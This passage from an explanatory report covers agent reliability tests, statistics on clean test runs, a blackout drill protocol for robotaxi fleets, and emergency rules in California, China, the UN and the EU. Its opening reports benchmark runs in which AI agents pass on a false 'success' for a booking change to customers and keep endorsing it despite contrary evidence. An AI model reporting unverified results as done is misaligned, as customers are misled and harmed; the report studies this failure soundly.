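| The wrong type of payment | The payment's identifier, in the same reply | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record | 47 of 58 |
| "Success" for a booking change that never happened | The unchanged booking | 101 of 141 |

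Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often fail tasks they are able to solve. A test that scores only success should therefore repeat each task several times both with and without the fault. This inconsistency is less of a problem in SSCBench, because He and colleagues looked for reliance on one particular false claim, which an agent would rarely make up on its own.

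Their main concern is whether the agent had also seen anything that contradicted the claim before using it. In the 101 runs where agents relied on the false "success", 57 agents never saw the unchanged booking, 27 saw it only afterwards, and 17 saw it beforehand. Agents relied on false information despite contrary evidence only in those last 17 runs. In the other 84, they didn't check or checked too late. The customer has the wrong flight in every case, but the remedies differ. An automatic check after each update would help in the 84 runs, while the 17 call for a model that makes better use of what it has read.

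The agents differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false claim in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it and relied on the claim in every run. The test's wording also affected the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, four of the agents together read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false claim in all 115 runs, up from 76.

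Of the 27 agents that saw the truth too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, but 14 of the 17 that saw it in time still endorsed it. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the damage. If an agent tells a customer at 3:00 that her flight has changed, she cancels her hotel at 3:02, and the agent corrects itself at 3:05, the agent has revised its belief but hasn't restored her booking.

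Automatic scoring can wrongly report that an agent relied on a false claim. He and colleagues gave a language model the logs and an explanation of each fault, and asked it to find the runs in which the agent had relied on the false claim. The model wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the claim, compared with five of the 32 runs without a fault. It seems to have detected the fault more readily than the agent's reliance on it.

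### Faults that arrive together

A system with ten dependencies needs ten tests if the testers remove one at a time. Testing every pair takes 45 more, and testing every group of three takes another 120. If each dependency either works or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations.

NIST (2016), the US standards institute, reports that most software failures depend on one or two factors and progressively fewer on three or more. Neither it nor other researchers had found a failure that involved more than six. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a short list of tests that together include every setting of every small group of factors. For example, ten on/off factors form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings. Each test covers one setting of every group at once, so 13 well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all.

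Covering arrays are meant for finding mistakes in software, and they give no special weight to the combinations of failures that real events produce. A blackout takes out the traffic signals, street lights, depot chargers and eventually the mobile masts, while the satellites and the cars' own batteries keep working. That combination is one of the 1,024 possible, but it may well not be among the 13 tested. A covering array also doesn't distinguish between a dependency that fails for a minute and one that fails for eight hours.

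Testers should therefore also start from the causes of failure. For a blackout, a failed cloud server, a faulty software update or a flood, they can list what stops working, in what order and for how long. A half-hour test, for example, would probably end before the batteries in the masts and the cars ran down.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of all blackouts. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a run of n clean tests is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

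p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes all of n tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. Thirty tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. It takes about 300 to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one of the 300 fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

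The rule requires independent tests, and a thousand cars in one blackout are not a thousand independent tests. They have the same software, the same assistants and the same dark streets. Medical researchers face this problem when they study many patients from a few clinics. If everyone in a group responds identically, then as HealthKnowledge's *Clustered data* explains, the effective sample size is the number of groups. For weaker similarity, PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* gives a factor by which to divide the sample:

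1 + (n − 1)r

where n is the size of each group and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike its members are. With 1,000 cars and r = 0.1, the factor is 100.9, so the cars are worth about ten independent tests. A company that saw no failures might claim a rate below 0.3%, when ten clean tests show only that it is below about 26%. More cars would hardly help, because however many there are, one blackout can't be worth more than 1/r tests, which is ten here.

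A company will never observe 300 real blackouts, but it can simulate that many, provided they differ in ways that matter, such as the district, the hour and the order of failures. The 1% limit then applies only to simulated blackouts, so the company also needs real drills to find out whether the simulator can be trusted.

### A protocol for a city-wide blackout

The protocol below tests a robotaxi fleet in an eight-hour blackout that also overloads the fleet's support staff. The company and the city should agree on the pass marks before the test. They might require that staff answer the hotline within 30 seconds, that no car delays an emergency vehicle by more than two minutes, and that the company stops taking new passengers within ten minutes of the alarm.

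1. Record several normal evenings, including how often each car asks for help and how long each answer takes. Outsiders don't have these figures. Axios reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey disclosed how often assistants step in.
2. Simulate 300 different blackouts with the whole fleet and only as many assistants as are normally on duty. The signals and street lights fail first, then the depot, then the masts.
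3. Put real staff under load. Assistants on a training shift answer requests from the simulator while people playing 911 dispatchers ring the hotline. The test could fit the 31 calls that San Francisco's dispatchers made into a single hour. Halfway through, half of the assistants lose their connection, as if their building had lost power too.
4. Hold a tabletop exercise with the city on the same scenario. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, and one of them should have to decide when to suspend the service. The fire department should have no crews to spare for moving cars, since San Francisco's received 801 calls in the 24 hours that included the blackout, 58% more than usual.
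5. Run a night drill on closed streets with 24 cars and two assistants.

The drill can be this small because the wait in the earlier queue model, W = N·s/c − T − s, depends on the number of cars per assistant, N/c, and not on the size of the fleet. There are 12 cars per assistant here, about the same as with 829 cars and 70 assistants. Suppose each answer takes a minute, and the organisers darken enough signals that each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. The model predicts a wait of

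24/2 − 10 − 1 = 1 minute

One assistant then leaves, and the predicted wait rises to 24 − 11 = 13 minutes, with 14 of the 24 cars standing still at any moment. An ambulance then has to cross the site, and an officer starts directing traffic at one junction. Later the organisers cut the mobile network. In the last hour they restore the network and half of the signals but leave the whole area marked as blacked out in the cars' software. They repeat the drill on another night without the marking, for comparison.

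| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The waits match the predictions | The queue model is sound, and the company can use it to plan staffing |
| The waits are much longer | The cars block one another, or assistants slow down under pressure |
| Marking the area cuts requests, but cars ignore the officer | The company has saved staff time at the expense of safety |
| Cars treat restored signals as dark | An outdated blackout mark is dangerous |
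| Without a network, cars leave the traffic lanes but fill the ambulance's route | The fallback works for one car but not for a fleet |
| The alarm sounds quickly, but the service runs for another hour | The delay lies in the decision, and a better detector won't help |
| Assistants keep up, but the hotline doesn't | Dispatchers need their own staff at the company |
| The drill goes worse than any of the 300 simulations | The simulator leaves out something important, so its 1% limit means little |

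A fleet that passes everything should repeat the test when it grows. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 assistants on duty, or 43 cars per assistant. Its November recall covered 4,488 cars, which would be 64 per assistant if the number of assistants stayed the same. Once the assistants are always busy, each extra car per assistant adds the length of one answer to the wait. If each answer took a minute, every stopped car would wait 21 minutes longer than in February.

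## What do regulators require when infrastructure fails?

After the December blackout, San Francisco asked California to make robotaxi companies plan for emergencies and test their plans in joint exercises. The state has so far set a few specific duties instead. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers in them.

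### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's DMV adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists two duties directly relevant to a blackout. A company must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials send it an electronic message closing an area to driverless cars, it must direct its fleet out within two minutes.

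The first duty needn't cost much if the company keeps staff for this line alone. Suppose San Francisco's dispatchers had made their 31 calls at random moments within one hour, and each call had lasted three and a half minutes. By the standard formula for telephone queues, about 30% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds with three agents, and about 3% with five. A real emergency would require more agents, because calls come in bunches and several cities may call at once.

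Under the second duty, a manufacturer has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes this as an obligation to "issue direction to its fleet", and the time limit applies to that instruction, not to the cars' exit. Cars already inside must still leave, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't. On 20 December the city sent its first message about the fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 PM, so under the new rules Waymo would have had to instruct its cars by 5:34. The instruction might not have moved the car that blocked the street if that car was waiting in the queue for an assistant.

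Both duties also depend on working communications. The city needs a telephone line and a data connection, the company needs its servers, and the cars need the mobile network. If the Wuhan cars did lose contact with Baidu's servers, none of the stopped cars would have received such an instruction, even if Baidu had issued it within seconds. Baidu would still have met the deadline under California's wording. A stored rule would work better. For example, cars could download the city's main emergency routes before each trip and avoid stopping on them whenever they lose contact.

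### Evidence before a permit, penalties after a failure

The DMV also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. According to the law firm Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The federal road safety agency has only encouraged companies to publish voluntary assessments, and most have submitted high-level descriptions of their products.

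A safety case is a natural place to show how a fleet handles a blackout. But the DMV grants a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, so whether a safety case covers blackouts depends largely on what the DMV's reviewers ask for.

The mileage requirement won't ensure that cars are tested during an outage. Ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. A hundred cars driving 50 miles a day each would finish one phase in ten days. In a city with four outages a year, they would have about a 10% chance of encountering an outage in that time.

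Once cars are in service, companies must report system failures and immobilised vehicles to the DMV. The DMV can respond by limiting the fleet's size, where and how fast the cars drive, or the weather they drive in, which is more proportionate than a suspension. In November, for example, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

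A new California law, SB 1246, allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout might have led to a fine, but the blockage on Grant Avenue might not have, since records show the car was there for only about ten minutes. The law's requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028.

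The maximum fine is small for a large company. Waymo told the commission that it makes tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. At a guess of $20 a trip, the fine equals the revenue from 500 trips, or less than an hour of business. But a fine also creates a public record of the obstruction, which may matter more than the money to a company that needs its permit.

### What San Francisco and Waymo told the commission

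SFMTA asked the commission to work with the DMV on a broader set of requirements. Each company would write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size and based on its performance in real emergencies. It would consult the affected agencies on the draft, then test the plan in tabletop exercises, and also on the road if a city asked. It would update the plan as its fleet or service area grew. It would also give local authorities the number, duration and location of its stoppages if they asked.

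The city's main reason is that the next emergency may be much worse. An earthquake could start gas fires and destroy roads at the same time, and stalled cars might block evacuation routes. The city also argued that voluntary cooperation is unreliable, because companies have worked with it most closely while a permit decision was pending.

In a filing two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no issue that needed a new rule, because it had already made improvements and had incident managers on duty around the clock. It also opposed a fixed response time for passengers who call customer support. Waymo argued that companies should instead describe the response times they expect, since staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars become more autonomous.

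That would be a good argument against a rule that fixed the number of staff. But a maximum waiting time lets a company choose how to meet it, and a company whose cars need less help can meet it with fewer people. Waymo also saw no sign that passengers generally wait too long. That may be true on an ordinary day, but an emergency standard has to be based on how long passengers wait during emergencies.

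The two sides also disagree about what data should be public. The commission already collects details of stoppages under CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, but San Francisco can't see how long they lasted or where they happened because Waymo claims confidentiality. The city wants the commission to list in advance which data are public. Waymo says such a list is unnecessary and would be slow to produce, and that any list should apply only to future reports. Waymo also warned that it might have to stop publishing its passenger safety plan if the commission demanded much more detail about internal procedures.

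Anyone on a public street can see a car stop there, so it's hard to treat the stop itself as a trade secret. A complete record of stops might still reveal where and when a company runs most of its cars. Giving the record to emergency planners some weeks later, under an agreement not to publish it, would meet most of the city's need at little commercial cost. But residents and researchers wouldn't see the record, and the city wants public access too.

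### Where the proceeding stands

The commission opened the proceeding, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports, new vehicle models and the publication of operational design domains. It contains no order on emergency plans or the disclosure of stoppages, and it leaves the proceeding open.

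The part on operational design domains would require more companies to publish a map of where their cars operate, along with the times of day, road types, weather and speeds. It misses an opportunity because it leaves out working traffic signals and mobile coverage, so a company could complete the list without disclosing whether its cars depend on either.

In late October, the commission was still adopting rules while drivers and local officials rallied outside its meeting for more local control, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports a 5–0 vote on airport service, which Baker's proposal also covered.

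San Diego's experience shows how emergencies can go unaddressed when agencies divide responsibility. The city's transit system protested against Waymo's expansion there, citing the San Francisco blackout and the risk that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved the expansion on 14 August and ruled the objection out of scope. They said that road safety was a matter for the DMV and that broader policy belonged in the rulemaking. The September proposal in that rulemaking didn't address the transit system's objection.

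Staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to passengers. Staff reviewed only whether the plan met the commission's existing requirements. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that by November, San Diego officials were again asking for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

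San Diego wants a say in whether robotaxis can operate there at all. The commission rejected a local veto years ago, and Waymo argues that a veto would make rules vary from city to city. That objection is much weaker against San Francisco's request, because the state would set one requirement for every city.

### China's draft standard

China halted robotaxi permits in response to the Wuhan outage, reportedly from April. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations were available again by late July.

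The more lasting response may be a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. ifeng Tech reported that drafters finished the approval draft, the version they submit for official sign-off, on 16 June. The standard would require the onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

This deals with a lost connection much more directly than California's deadlines do, because it applies to what the car does when no instruction can reach it. But its effect depends heavily on how "reasonable" is interpreted. A car that stops in the fast lane, as the Wuhan cars apparently did, has also acted locally and without help. Unless the final text or its tests exclude such a stop, Baidu could argue that its cars already complied.

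### International and European rules

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways with a person ready to take over. The car must normally give that person at least ten seconds to do so before it begins stopping by itself.

The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would also cover driverless vehicles. The proposed guidance for it, which may differ from the final text, still allows a vehicle to stop in its current lane. SAE International's 2021 definition does too, so neither contains the minimum standard that Smith wants. UN approval rules also bind only the countries that apply them, and neither the United States nor China has joined the main agreement behind them.

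The European Union's AI Act sets one general requirement for many kinds of system. Article 15 requires high-risk AI to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in "the environment in which the system operates", which would cover a failed network or a missing laboratory result. Redundancy is one way to comply and "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but Article 15 does not require such plans. It also gives no number to test resilience against, so technical standards will have to supply one.

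Whether the article applies depends on the system's use. Annex III of the Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system that protects a substation from overload would probably qualify, while one that only forecasts tomorrow's demand probably wouldn't. The annex also lists emergency patient triage. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle approval law.

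The EU has postponed all these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool could belong to both groups. Until then, the nearest equivalent for power grids is voluntary advice such as CISA's.

### A plan, a capability or a result

A regulator can require a company to write a plan, to build a system with a certain capability, or to achieve a measured result.

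| Rule | What the company must do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California's 30-second answer | Answer first responders quickly | Result |
| California's two-minute order | Send an instruction to its cars | An action, whatever the cars then do |
| California's safety case | Show that cars and operations are safe | Capability, with evidence |
| SB 1246 | Avoid obstructing responders for over 30 minutes | Result |
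| The commission's passenger safety plan | Describe its procedures | Plan |
| San Francisco's request (not adopted) | Write a plan and test it with the city | Plan and result |
| China's standard (draft) | Build cars that can act without a connection | Capability |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Build cars that stop if nobody takes over | Capability |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (postponed) | Build systems that resist faults | Capability |

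California is the only one of these jurisdictions that measures results, but it does so in real emergencies. Answering a thousand routine calls in ten seconds each shows very little about how a company will perform when every dispatcher calls at once, so it may not learn that it can't comply until an ambulance is waiting. Engineers can check a capability requirement before anyone depends on it, but they usually test one vehicle at a time, so a fleet can still block a city even if each car passes every test.

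San Francisco's request would cover both, but exercises take dispatchers and firefighters away from other work, and a small company with 20 cars could spend more on them than its fleet justifies. The city's proposal to scale the requirements with fleet size is a sensible answer, though it doesn't set the size at which a full drill would become necessary.

### Failures that no rule covers yet

The queue for assistance that stopped Waymo's cars is still largely unregulated. The 30-second limit applies to phone calls from first responders, not to cars' requests for help from Waymo's assistants. The DMV sets qualifications and training for those assistants, but the duties it has announced do not limit how many cars one assistant may serve or how long a car may wait in a lane for an answer. SB 1246's support requirements could change that in 2028.

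These rules also don't specify when a company must stop taking passengers. Waymo continued for almost an hour after requests surged, and the DMV's power to restrict a fleet would have been of little use in that time. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum charge reserve for waiting, so a company could comply with all of them and still have its cars run out of charge in a traffic jam.

Silent faults are harder to regulate because they rarely trigger a report. The DMV's data includes immobilised cars, but a car that treats working signals as dark because of an outdated blackout mark keeps moving, and may not be recorded anywhere until it commits a violation or has a collision. Article 15 would cover inconsistent data in principle, but until at least the end of 2027, a hospital could keep using a triage tool that fills in normal values for missing tests without breaching the article.

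Regulation covers ordinary software agents the least. Refunding a cancelled trip isn't among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so the robustness requirements in Article 15 won't apply to an agent that reads an incomplete booking and refunds €490 instead of €515. Consumer law may entitle the customer to the missing €25, but the customer will get it only if someone notices the error.
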